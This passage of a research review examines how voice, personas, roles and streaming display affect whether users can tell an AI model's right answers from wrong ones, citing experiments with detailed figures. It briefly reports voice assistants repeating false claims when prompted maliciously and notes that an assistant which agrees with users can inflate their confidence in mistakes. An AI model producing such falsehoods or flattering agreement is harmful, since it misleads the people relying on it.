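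Listeners cannot restore the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers by being stricter with everything they hear, because right and wrong answers now leave more similar impressions. Being stricter would have worked if the voice had instead raised every rating by 0.3, since that would only have made listeners more lenient.

Dividing the gap by the spread of the ratings gives a rough equivalent of the sensitivity measure $d'$, which in the first experiment was about 0.46 for readers and 0.32 for listeners. If people used the best possible threshold to accept or reject each answer, readers would be right about 59% of the time and listeners about 56%. Listeners did only modestly worse, mainly because readers were not good at spotting the errors either.

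Some of the narrowing may come from the rating scale, which stops at 7 and so left accurate answers less room to rise than inaccurate ones. The two groups also differed in more than sound, since one believed it was using a search engine and the other a smart speaker. Each person received only three wrong answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other kinds of mistake.

Gaiser and Utz also varied whether the answer named its source. In both experiments, listeners found an answer with no source about as credible as one from a reputable source. Readers rated unsourced answers as less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether listeners and readers differ in this respect.

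A text chat also differs from a search result in how credible it seems. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) presented the same information, some accurate and some partly inaccurate, as static text from Wikipedia, as a text reply from ChatGPT and as speech from Alexa. Participants judged the information more credible in the conversational formats, including ChatGPT's written replies. Some of what looks like an effect of voice may therefore be an effect of conversation, which would remain if a product turned the voice off.

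In *Hearing or Reading*, listeners noticed contradictions less often than readers did. One passage, for example, listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms. Utz gives two reasons why listeners miss such errors. A conversation feels like dealing with an intelligent being, so people assume that what they hear is true, as they would with another person. Speech is also harder to process, and listeners can't reread it. A more mechanical voice should help if listeners miss errors because the assistant seems like a person, but not if they miss them because speech is hard to inspect. In that case, the user needs something to look at.

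### What listeners cannot do

A listener cannot reread an answer, skip to the part that matters, or glance at a source, and has to remember the beginning while hearing the end. These limits should matter more as answers get longer.

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, with seven versions of a question-answering system and 75 people for each. Each participant judged 40 answers to questions that people had typed into Google. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer didn't change their pay. Exactly half of the answers were right, so guessing would lead to the correct decision 50% of the time.

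One version gave only the answer, and another added the system's confidence. The rest also gave the title of a Wikipedia article and evidence from it: the sentence containing the answer, the whole surrounding passage, or a summary that González and colleagues wrote themselves. The sentence and the summary each took about 15 seconds to hear, and the passage took 30 to 40.

| What came with the answer | Correct decisions, heard | Correct decisions, read |
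|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence only | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a summary | 71.3% | not tested |
| Confidence and a full passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Listeners did clearly worse with the passage than with the sentence. Readers did slightly better with the passage, but that difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that the same passage is more useful on a page than aloud. With the passage, readers accepted right answers about 55 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 41 points for listeners. Because half of the answers were right, this gap equals twice the accuracy minus 100%.

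When González and colleagues gave people a single sentence of evidence, listeners and readers did almost equally well. This suggests that speech need not make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when there is little to remember. Gaiser and Utz did find that speech made people worse at this. However, González and colleagues paid participants for good judgements and gave them a confidence figure with every explanation, which probably made them listen harder than someone asking a smart speaker a casual question.

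The summary was as short as the single sentence but held more information, and it did not help listeners significantly more than the confidence figure alone. Dense spoken answers seem to be a problem, as well as long ones, so packing the same facts into fewer words may help very little.

One of the system's mistakes shows how evidence can mislead. Asked how many baseball teams play in the National League, it answered 30. The sentence it offered as evidence gave 30 as the total for two leagues before saying that each league has 15. A listener therefore hears the wrong answer apparently confirmed before hearing the right one. Readers could look back at the sentence, but that only helps those who do it, and many did not. People tended to make mistakes on the same questions whether they read or listened.

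Nearly 65% of listeners found the passage too long, while more than 85% of readers thought its length was about right. At least 80% of people found the explanation helpful in every version that had one, and just as many found the confidence figure helpful, even though these versions led to quite different results. So asking users whether a spoken answer is too long is probably more useful than asking whether it helps.

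Speech also seems to make numbers harder to use. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 218 people to decide whether to salt the roads on each of 12 imaginary evenings. Salting cost $1,000 and an icy unsalted road cost $3,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Some people read a forecast and others heard the same words, both with a chart that had its temperature scale removed. Another group saw only a complete chart.

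Compared with the other groups, listeners more often failed to salt roads when they should have and more often salted them needlessly. Yet they were more confident in their decisions than readers were (85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). Ratings of trust in the forecasts did not differ significantly, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers had tried to make the speech easy to follow. The voice slowed to 70% of its normal speed for numbers and slowed further for words such as "possibly". Listeners could replay the recording, but 69% usually played it only once, and just 12 people mentioned writing the numbers down. The experiment used weather forecasts rather than AI answers, and none of the forecasts was wrong, so it tested how well people used correct information. It still gives a reason to show numbers on a screen even when the assistant speaks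 them.

### How human the voice sounds

The self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found no detectable difference between its human-like and machine-like voices over 648 trials. This is indirect evidence against the idea that people believe spoken answers mainly because the assistant seems human, since a more human voice should then make them believe more.

The advice had a large influence with either voice. After hearing only two or three sentences of it, people gave up almost half of the diagnoses that the AI disputed. The experiment could not show whether they were right to follow the advice.

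People's confidence in their diagnosis rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points, and people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A voice assistant that tends to agree with its users could make them more confident in their mistakes, regardless of how it sounds.

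The experiment rules out an effect of voice on confidence more firmly than an effect on changes of diagnosis. The data are consistent with a difference in confidence between the voices of at most about a third of a point, compared with a full point between agreement and disagreement. The coefficients imply that after a contradiction, a typical participant changed diagnosis about 45% of the time with the human-like voice and 42% with the machine-like one. But there were only 162 such trials per voice, so the true difference could be 10 percentage points or more.

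Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more natural, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent. The similar competence ratings may explain why it had no extra influence, since the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues also found that reliance follows perceived competence more closely than warmth.

Other research has had mixed results. According to Communications of the ACM, Mateusz Dubiel, Anastasia Sergeeva and Luis Leiva found that synthetic voice cues directly affect people's choices. Stokes and colleagues compared six synthetic voices and found no significant difference in decision quality or trust, although higher-pitched voices made people slightly more confident. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes a trivia experiment in which people who rated an AI agent as more human-like were less likely to change their answers to match it.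 This is a correlation with people's own ratings, so it does not show that making an agent more human-like would reduce its influence.

A human-like voice may affect people's opinion of a system more than their acceptance of a particular answer. Schmitt (2025), in *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, argues from a review of earlier research that lifelike voices lead people to overestimate what a system can do. Schmitt attributes this to the combination of pitch, rhythm, pacing and pauses, so an experiment that changes only one of them may find no effect. University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that human-like voice qualities made assistants more enjoyable, which in turn reduced both the security risk people perceived and their intention to stop using the assistant. Security risk is separate from whether answers are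 right, but a product team that chose voices by user retention would probably pick the more human one, without learning from retention whether users had become worse at judging answers.

The voices in these experiments also sounded less human than the best ones do now. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used a modern speech generator, but participants still rated both voices as fairly artificial, and both read from a script. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) describes Dessa, a speech model that the payments company Block previewed in October 2026 with hand-picked demonstrations. It listens while it talks, interrupts, laughs in mid-sentence and murmurs along as people do. Finding no difference between two recorded voices is weak evidence about a system that behaves like this.

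Croucher argues that a robotic voice used to protect people because they could tell at once that they weren't hearing a person. That is a good reason to keep an assistant's voice recognisably artificial, even if the voice has no effect on how much people believe the answers. The self-diagnosis experiment does not support the separate claim that a robotic voice makes people more careful.

### Voice settings and the evidence for them

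When users can look at a screen, text is the safer default for answers that are long or numerical, or where a mistake would be serious. Speech is often the only practical choice for someone who is driving, and it can be essential for people who are blind or have difficulty reading. For these users, the aim should be to make spoken answers easier to judge.

The voice mode also needs its own reliability test. Winsome Marketing's *When You Ask Your AI Voice Bot to Lie, It Often Will* describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used 20 false claims to try to make three voice assistants produce falsehoods. When the prompts were malicious, ChatGPT Voice did so half the time and Gemini Live 45% of the time, while Alexa+ never did. Most users don't ask for falsehoods, and the figures don't include a comparison with each assistant's own text mode. But voice products can differ greatly,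 so a buyer should not assume that results for one apply to another.

An on-screen transcript lets people reread an answer. Readers did seven points better than listeners with the full Wikipedia passage, which suggests that this is useful. A transcript will not cancel the voice's effect on belief, because participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiment could see the text and still rated spoken answers as more accurate. No group in González and colleagues' experiment had both speech and text, and people who have just heard an answer may not bother to read it. A team that adds a transcript should therefore test it with some answers it knows to be wrong. The transcript should at least stay on the screen after the voice stops, because people can't see a contradiction between the first and last sentences until then.

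The evidence for keeping spoken answers short is fairly good, provided they are also simple. An assistant asked about the discounted train ticket could say aloud that the fare is not refundable, give the one rule that decides this, and show the full fare conditions on the screen. This combines the version that worked best for listeners with the one that worked best for readers, though González and colleagues did not test the combination.

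The content on the screen matters too. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model wrote those explanations itself, while the Wikipedia passages were outside evidence that could contradict the system's answer. A long transcript of the assistant elaborating on its own claim may not help the way the fare conditions would.

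**Spoken confidence and sources.** In González and colleagues' experiment, stating the system's confidence in a few words raised listeners' correct decisions from 57.2% to 68.1%, the largest gain from any single addition. The researchers had first adjusted the confidence figures to match the system's actual accuracy, and mismatched figures could easily do harm. Naming the source aloud also seems worth the extra seconds. Listeners in Gaiser and Utz's experiments rated answers from disreputable sources lower, which they could do only when the voice named the source.

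There is little evidence that a machine-like voice helps users calibrate their trust. Participants in the self-diagnosis experiment found it less pleasant and harder to understand, which also makes an assistant's answers harder to check. In an exploratory comparison, Stokes and colleagues found lower trust ratings for forecasts in Indian and Kenyan accents than for the same forecasts in British and American ones, although accent has no bearing on whether a forecast is right.

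A more promising idea is to vary the voice with how sure the system is. About half of the people who commented on González and colleagues' answer-only version asked for this. Listeners already treat hesitation and slow speech as signs of doubt, so a voice that hesitated only when the system was unsure could serve the same purpose as a well-placed written hedge. If the same hesitations were added at random to make the assistant sound natural, users would learn to ignore them or would doubt the wrong answers.

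## Choosing a face, a name and a role

Designers can make a written assistant seem like a person by giving it a first name, a portrait, a chatty style or a role such as friend or official adviser. ChatGPT and Gemini have product names, while Claude is also a human first name. Banks have given chatbots women's names, such as Erica and Cora, both cited in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026).

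A name or portrait is the same beside every answer, so it should mainly make users more or less likely to accept answers in general. The effect of a role is harder to predict because a role usually also changes what the assistant writes.

### The average effect of human-like cues

Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis of how human-like cues affect people's social responses to text chatbots. Meta-analyses often report an average effect as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine studies that used different scales.

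For example, if scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.35 means that the average person with the human-like version scores higher than about 64% of people with the plainer one. A random person from the first group would outscore a random person from the second about 60% of the time. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Social responses include people's feelings about a chatbot, such as trust, and their behaviour towards it. Both are different from calibration. A trust score can rise because users have stopped doubting right answers or because they have started believing wrong ones, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

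Suppose human-like cues raised trust by $g = 0.35$ and made every answer seem sounder by the same amount. A user who had accepted 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones would then accept about 80% and 44%. They would make more correct decisions overall with an assistant that is right more than about 54% of the time, and fewer with a less accurate one. The increase in trust may also not affect which answers users accept, since trust often changes without a change in reliance.

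### Two studies across ten countries

An average over many studies also hides which cues had an effect, and on whom. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, now an old model, about everyday subjects such as food.

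In a questionnaire, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Listing human traits in a questionnaire can lead people to agree with ideas they would not have raised themselves.

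The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. One treatment gave the chatbot either a human-like or a machine-like design. The human-like design had a human emoji as its portrait, the name Alex or a local equivalent, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and replied quickly and consistently in a neutral tone. A separate treatment made the chatbot more sociable by having it show more warmth and empathy and ask more follow-up questions. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

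On a five-point scale, the human-like design raised perceived human-likeness by 0.20 points and sociability raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. The design treatment changed all the design features at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 0.20 came from the name or the emoji. Response speed may account for much of the increase, since many people in the first study mentioned it.

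Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change detectably. This matters because Zhou and colleagues found that reliance follows perceived competence more closely than warmth. An assistant can also seem more human without seeming more able. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) divide perceived human-likeness into appearance, capacity (such as thinking and feeling) and personality, and count competence as just one part of personality.

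Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also measured trust with a game played for money. Each participant started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. These points were tripled, and the AI then decided how many to return. A person who expected a fair return would send a lot. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations.

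With about 600 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so a true effect larger than about 0.12 is unlikely. Even an effect of 0.12 would be below the 0.2 benchmark for a small effect. People sent more messages to the human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations, but did not trust it with more money.

The game is a poor measure of whether people believe an answer, though. The researchers told players that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so the amount sent mostly shows whether people expected it to be generous. Someone could expect an assistant to keep the points and still trust what it says about a train ticket. The researchers came closer with a questionnaire, in which they asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either. But the researchers did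 not plant any right or wrong answers, so they could not measure calibration.

Self-reported trust rose among Brazilians who used a more human-like chatbot. Among Japanese participants, it fell with the human-like design when the chatbot was not also made more sociable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture and that one set of rules will not suit every country.

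That may be right, but the evidence is limited. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The analysis made 108 comparisons across six countries, six outcomes and three treatments, and about five of them would look significant by chance alone. The results are too weak to justify giving Brazilian users a portrait and Japanese users a robot, but they are a good reason to test a persona separately in each large market.

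### Photo, name and writing style

Reani and colleagues separated the cues that the ten-country project had combined. They randomly assigned 1,256 people, mostly in the US, to one of eight versions of a chatbot that recommended an investment. The chatbot had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style. The friendly style also came with pauses and "thinking" dots, which may be a separate cue.

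People then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The table averages over the other two cues.

| Cue | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 4.00 | 3.71 | +0.29 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | +0.20 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | +0.01 |

Writing style had the clearest effect, while the photo's effect was borderline and the name made no difference. A chatbot with David's name and face but the procedural style scored slightly lower than the fully machine-like one, though that difference could easily be due to chance. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, an earlier experiment with healthcare chatbots, also found that wording had a strong effect, with human-like wording raising ratings of human-likeness from 3.76 to 4.83.

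This is awkward for a design team, because the people who choose the portrait may have no control over how the model writes.

None of the three cues, alone or combined, significantly changed people's trust in the chatbot's competence or their emotional trust in it. Reani and colleagues nevertheless argue that the cues build trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. In their data, people who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted its competence more (a correlation of 0.39) and felt more emotional trust in it (0.59).

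The second step is only a correlation between ratings of human-likeness and trust in competence, and someone who enjoyed the conversation might well give high marks for both. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.39 were causal, that would raise trust in competence by only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39). The experiment could not have reliably detected an effect that small, so it might exist, but a designer could probably ignore it.

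*My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025) also reports that human-like cues did not build trust in a chatbot.

### Human-like advisers that are sometimes wrong

The experiments so far measured trust without checking whether people accepted wrong answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) checked this. Participants in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave a first answer, read advice from three AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. For 88 people, the advisers had photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. Tsuchiya and Baba compared this group with 89 people from an earlier experiment whose advisers had none of these features.

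The table shows how often people switched to the majority's advice when it contradicted their first answer. The figures for wrong advice are 100% minus the relative self-reliance (RSR) that Tsuchiya and Baba report.

| Prediction task | Right advice, plain | Right advice, human-like | Wrong advice, plain | Wrong advice, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65% | 64% | 62% | 57% |
| Reoffending | 43% | 46% | 32% | 26% |
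| Dating | 48% | 55% | 42% | 44% |

None of the differences between plain and human-like advisers was statistically significant, including those in final accuracy. Averaged over the three tasks, people with human-like advisers switched to wrong advice about 3 percentage points less often. The standard error is about 5 points, so the data are also consistent with an increase of up to about 7 points. The comparison also used people recruited for different experiments, who may have differed in other ways. A large increase in overreliance looks unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

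Agreement among the advisers mattered far more than their faces. With plain advisers on the income task, people switched in 84% of disagreements when all three advisers agreed and 44% when one dissented. The gaps were similar on the other tasks. Designers who show users several named "experts" should therefore check whether those experts are really independent before working on their portraits.

People found the advisers with human-like faces more useful on the dating task, and on the income task those faces made them feel more strongly that the decision had been their own. People might have rated the human-like version higher in a satisfaction survey, even though it made no detectable difference to their decisions.

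### The role an assistant plays

An assistant's role shows users whom it speaks for, such as a colleague, a company or a government office. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied this with 61 community health workers (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs are local women who support maternal and child health. Those in the study averaged about 15 years of experience, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

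The researchers showed ASHAs mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots. Info-Bot gave only the advice. ASHA-Bot reported what most ASHAs in the area did, and ASHA-Friend-Bot told a story about another ASHA. Health-Dept-Bot displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines.

Each worker saw four answers and said whether she would follow each one. Two were to routine questions with a clear correct answer, and two were to harder questions where official guidance clashed with local realities. Half of the answers prepared for the study were wrong. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

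| Chatbot | Routine, right advice followed | Routine, wrong advice followed | Hard, right advice followed | Hard, wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| ASHA-Bot | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
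| Health-Dept-Bot | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

On routine questions, workers accepted 90% of the friend bot's wrong advice and only 9.1% of the health department bot's. They also accepted 90.5% of the department bot's right advice, so they weren't just rejecting whatever it said. The samples are tiny, and the 9.1% is one acceptance out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. Still, the gap between the two bots is much too large to be chance, and it appeared again on the hard questions.

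This is surprising for two reasons. The department bot seems to have made workers much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a cue that is the same for every answer should not do. In Skitka's account of automation bias, people defer to apparent authority, but these workers did the opposite when the bot was wrong.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the official tone made workers stop and think. One worker who spotted a mistake said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". The friend bot's stories, by contrast, felt like a colleague agreeing with them.

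Another explanation is that the chatbots' messages differed in content as well as style. One question was about a mother who wants to give birth in a hospital but whose family objects. The right advice was to keep counselling the family. In the wrong version, the friend bot said that another ASHA had stopped counselling when the family resisted, which could easily have happened. The department bot said that official guidelines told ASHAs not to insist, which the workers had reason to doubt because the same health system had trained them. The department bot's false claims were therefore easier to catch.

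The name, picture and wording all changed together, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the wording, or isolate the effect of the emblem. A cleaner test would put the same sentence under each name and picture, and then vary the sentence under a single name. The researchers also did not balance the questions exactly across the chatbots, so some chatbots may have had mistakes that were easier to spot. The workers said what they would do but did not have to act on it.

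The result probably also depends on the user's expertise. An experienced health worker can compare an official-sounding claim with her training, but a train passenger who reads "according to our fare conditions" usually has nothing to compare it with and may just believe it.

Users preferred the friend bot, whose mistakes they were also most likely to follow. It won 53 of its 61 head-to-head comparisons, and the department bot won 11. A team that chose the role users liked best would therefore have made them more likely to follow wrong answers.

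However, friendliness does not always make people like or trust a chatbot more. In a US sample of 628 people, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked chatbots less, and trusted their competence less, when the chatbots were prompted to act as companions. Claims of a relationship with the user were a consistent cause. The friend bot in India made no such claim. It passed on a colleague's experience, a kind of information these workers already relied on in their jobs.

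### Does human-like design cause overtrust?

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues describe a common worry in *All Too Human?*, that people may form emotional connections with human-like AI and come to rely on it too much. The experiments give little support to the simpler claim that designers often take from this, that names and faces make people believe wrong answers. A photo had at most a small effect on how human a chatbot seemed, and a name had none. The one experiment that combined faces and names with known wrong advice found no detectable increase in overreliance.

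A human-like chatbot can seem warmer or more likable without persuading anyone of a false answer. The effect of human-like features may also depend on how sociable the chatbot is without them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that GPT-4o is already very sociable by default, so even their machine-like chatbot could converse fluently. A name and an emoji add little to that. By the same reasoning, removing the name from a fluent assistant will do little to make its users more careful.

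The health workers' results are much better evidence of a danger, though a narrower one. An assistant that presents advice as a trusted colleague's experience can get people to accept mistakes they might otherwise question. This effect depends on what the assistant claims about its source, so a chatbot with no face could produce it too.

The longer-term worry is unresolved, because a four- or five-minute conversation about food can't show what happens after a lonely person has talked to the same named character every evening for a year. Evidence that a portrait is harmless in a quick question-and-answer product should not reassure a company that sells companionship.

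### Choosing between the options

Having **no persona**, only a plain label such as "Assistant", is a sensible default for most question-answering products. None of these experiments shows that a face or first name helps people judge answers, so leaving them out does not worsen calibration. It may reduce engagement, since people wrote more messages to the human-like chatbot. A plain label also does little by itself to stop people from trusting wrong answers, because the health workers still followed more than half of Info-Bot's wrong advice. The option has failed if users reject more right answers than they do with a persona and catch no more of the wrong ones.

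**A product name.** A distinctive name lets people tell others which assistant gave an answer, report a mistake and look up the product's record. None of these experiments tested whether such a name affects trust. The risk is that one name covers tasks on which the assistant's reliability differs widely, such as grammar and tax advice. Testers can check for this by asking users how likely the assistant is to be right on each kind of task. If users give the same estimate for tasks on which its accuracy differs, they may be treating the name as a guarantee for all of them.

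**A first name.** The comparison between "David" and "bot#156" suggests that a first name has very little effect by itself, so a company can reasonably choose one because it is easy to remember or say aloud. But a first name is rarely the only human cue. Once a bank calls its chatbot Erica, someone will probably want to add a portrait and a chatty style, and style is the cue with the clearest effect. The team should therefore test the complete persona against the plain version, using answers it knows to be right or wrong. If people accept more of both, the persona has made them more lenient without improving their judgement, which higher warmth ratings would not reveal.

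**An institutional role** is the only option with evidence of a large benefit, though only from 61 experienced workers looking at mock-ups. It makes most sense when the institution takes responsibility for the answers and users know its rules well enough to notice a false one. A hospital could reasonably use it for staff guidance. For the general public, an official role could just as easily make mistakes more convincing, so a railway should test this by showing passengers some wrong fare rules in the official voice and counting how many they accept.

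The role can also discourage people from asking questions. Health workers said they would feel judged if they asked the department bot about menstruation or family planning, and some found it too strict for everyday doubts. A drop in embarrassing or basic questions after the change would be a warning sign, even if users judged the remaining answers well.

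## Choosing how the answer appears on screen

Designers decide what the user sees while a language model is writing its answer. Most chatbots stream the text, mainly so the user can start reading sooner. A product can also show the whole answer at once, display a typing indicator during the wait, slow the text to a readable pace, or add an artificial delay.

These settings affect how long the user waits for the first word, how fast the text then appears, and how long the whole answer takes. Experiments that seem to contradict each other have often varied different parts of this timing.

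### Effort, waiting and belief

People often judge the quality of something by the effort they think went into it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Justin Kruger and colleagues found in 2004 that people rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make (cited in Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *Worth the Wait?*, 2026).

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, found something similar in five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some users got their results at once, while others waited and watched a display of the work, such as a list of the airlines the site was searching. People could prefer the slower site even when the results were identical, an effect Buell and Norton named the labour illusion.

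The display affected how much users valued the service more than the work or the wait did. Chen and colleagues report that changing how many sites the service actually searched made no difference to users' valuations. The display raised valuations at every wait length tested, from 10 to 60 seconds, though they tended to fall as the wait grew. Valuing a service is different from believing it. Someone may be grateful to a travel site for searching 20 airlines without thinking its fares are more likely to be right.

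In seven studies with 1,928 people, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. The effect was the opposite for human predictions. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction was hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they did not see an algorithm's effort as a sign of a better prediction.

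These findings are compatible because searching more airlines plausibly improves the result, while a computer that struggles with a calculation may just seem like a bad computer. A delay could help or hurt a chatbot, depending on whether the user thinks the question needs thought.

Delaying the answer might also help by giving the user time to think. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, suggest slowing an algorithm down when it informs an important decision, such as whether to grant parole. If people use the time well, they may get better at telling good advice from bad.

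### An accidental experiment on a French chatbot arena

The best evidence about streaming comes from compar:IA, a public website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie.

In March 2026, the site began storing first answers to save money. When a visitor typed an opening prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random for that model whether to stream a fresh answer or replay one of the model's stored answers to the same prompt. It kept up to five answers for each prompt and deleted them after 48 hours without use.

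To make replays look like streaming, the developers had the software split the stored text into about 15 pieces with short pauses between them. But the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced text. As a result, the median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer to the same prompts.

The public data show which answers were replays but not which others could have been, so Chen and colleagues had to work out which answers were eligible for the draw. They found 11,699, of which 65% were replays. The replay share jumped from 42% to 74% in early April and varied between prompts, so they compared answers from the same model to the same prompt and adjusted for the week.

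In these comparisons, replays and fresh answers went to visitors with similar experience of the site at similar times of day, and both appeared about equally often on each side of the screen. Replays were only 1.3% longer than fresh answers. Of all replays in the period, 93% matched an earlier fresh answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public data. We would expect all this if the draw was random.

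The main analysis estimates how a replay changes the chance of winning a decisive vote, meaning one that picks a winner. In simplified form, it is

$$W = \beta\,(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}) + \text{adjustments} + \text{error}$$

where $W$ is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost, and each $R$ is 1 if that answer was a replay and 0 if it was fresh. The bracket is zero when both answers were replays or both were fresh. The adjustments cover the week, the pair of models and the prompt.

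Across 1,005 decisive votes, $\beta$, the penalty for replaying a stored answer, was −25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. The raw votes show the same pattern, with replays winning 22% of 474 decisive votes against fresh answers. A stored answer can be out of date, but the penalty was still 24.7 points when prompts that depended on the date were excluded.

Most visitors did not vote, and many who did declared a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty is 15.9 points. Among all eligible answers, including those without votes, a replay reduced the share that won by 1.5 points, from a baseline of 11.2%, and increased the share that lost by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 11.0%. The 25.8-point penalty therefore describes people who had a clear preference, and is weak evidence of how many visitors noticed or cared.

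### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Random assignment rules out systematic differences between the fresh and stored answers, but the wording still varied from one answer to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared votes on the same text when it was streamed and when it was replayed all at once. Among the 265 texts with decisive votes in both conditions, a text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

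This comparison was not fully random, because a text had to appear fresh before the site could replay it. But for 44 of the texts, every appearance was eligible for the random draw, and the penalty for those texts was about the same, 28 points (standard error 9).

Voters could attach tags to explain their choice. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often they applied each tag to an answer shown at once, with standard errors in brackets.

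| Tag | Same prompt and model | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 (5.2) | −23.2 (3.5) |
| Useful | −6.3 (4.8) | −9.1 (3.1) |
| Superficial | +12.7 (4.0) | +12.2 (3.0) |
| Incorrect | +8.0 (2.9) | +7.0 (2.1) |

The last row matters most for calibration. Voters were 7 points more likely to tag the same text as incorrect when it appeared at once. That is a large change, since the tag's average rate in these votes was only 5.8%. The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more reliable.

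A text is equally accurate at either speed, so voters were miscalibrated with at least one of the displays. The data don't show which, because nobody scored the answers for accuracy. If a text said that Paris is the capital of France, voters who called it incorrect were wrong, and the harm came from showing the text all at once. If the text contained a mistake, streaming may have made voters more likely to miss it. For the same reason, the data can't show whether either display helped voters tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

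The tags are also weak evidence of what visitors believed. They were optional, and visitors chose them along with the vote, so someone who already disliked an answer may have picked "incorrect" as a reason for the vote. Chen and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people say how likely a specific claim is to be right before they judge the answer overall, and the experimenter knows whether the claim is right.

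Visitors vote by comparing two answers, so an instant answer may look worse because the text beside it is visibly being written. Visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which helps separate the effect of this contrast from the effect of instant display itself. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% got a thumbs-up and 1.5% a thumbs-down. A replay got 3.0 percentage points fewer thumbs-up and 2.1 points more thumbs-down beside a fresh answer, compared with 1.4 points fewer and 0.9 points more beside another replay. Roughly half of the penalty therefore remained when neither answer was streaming. Most chatbots show one answer at a time, so the smaller figures are a better guide to them.

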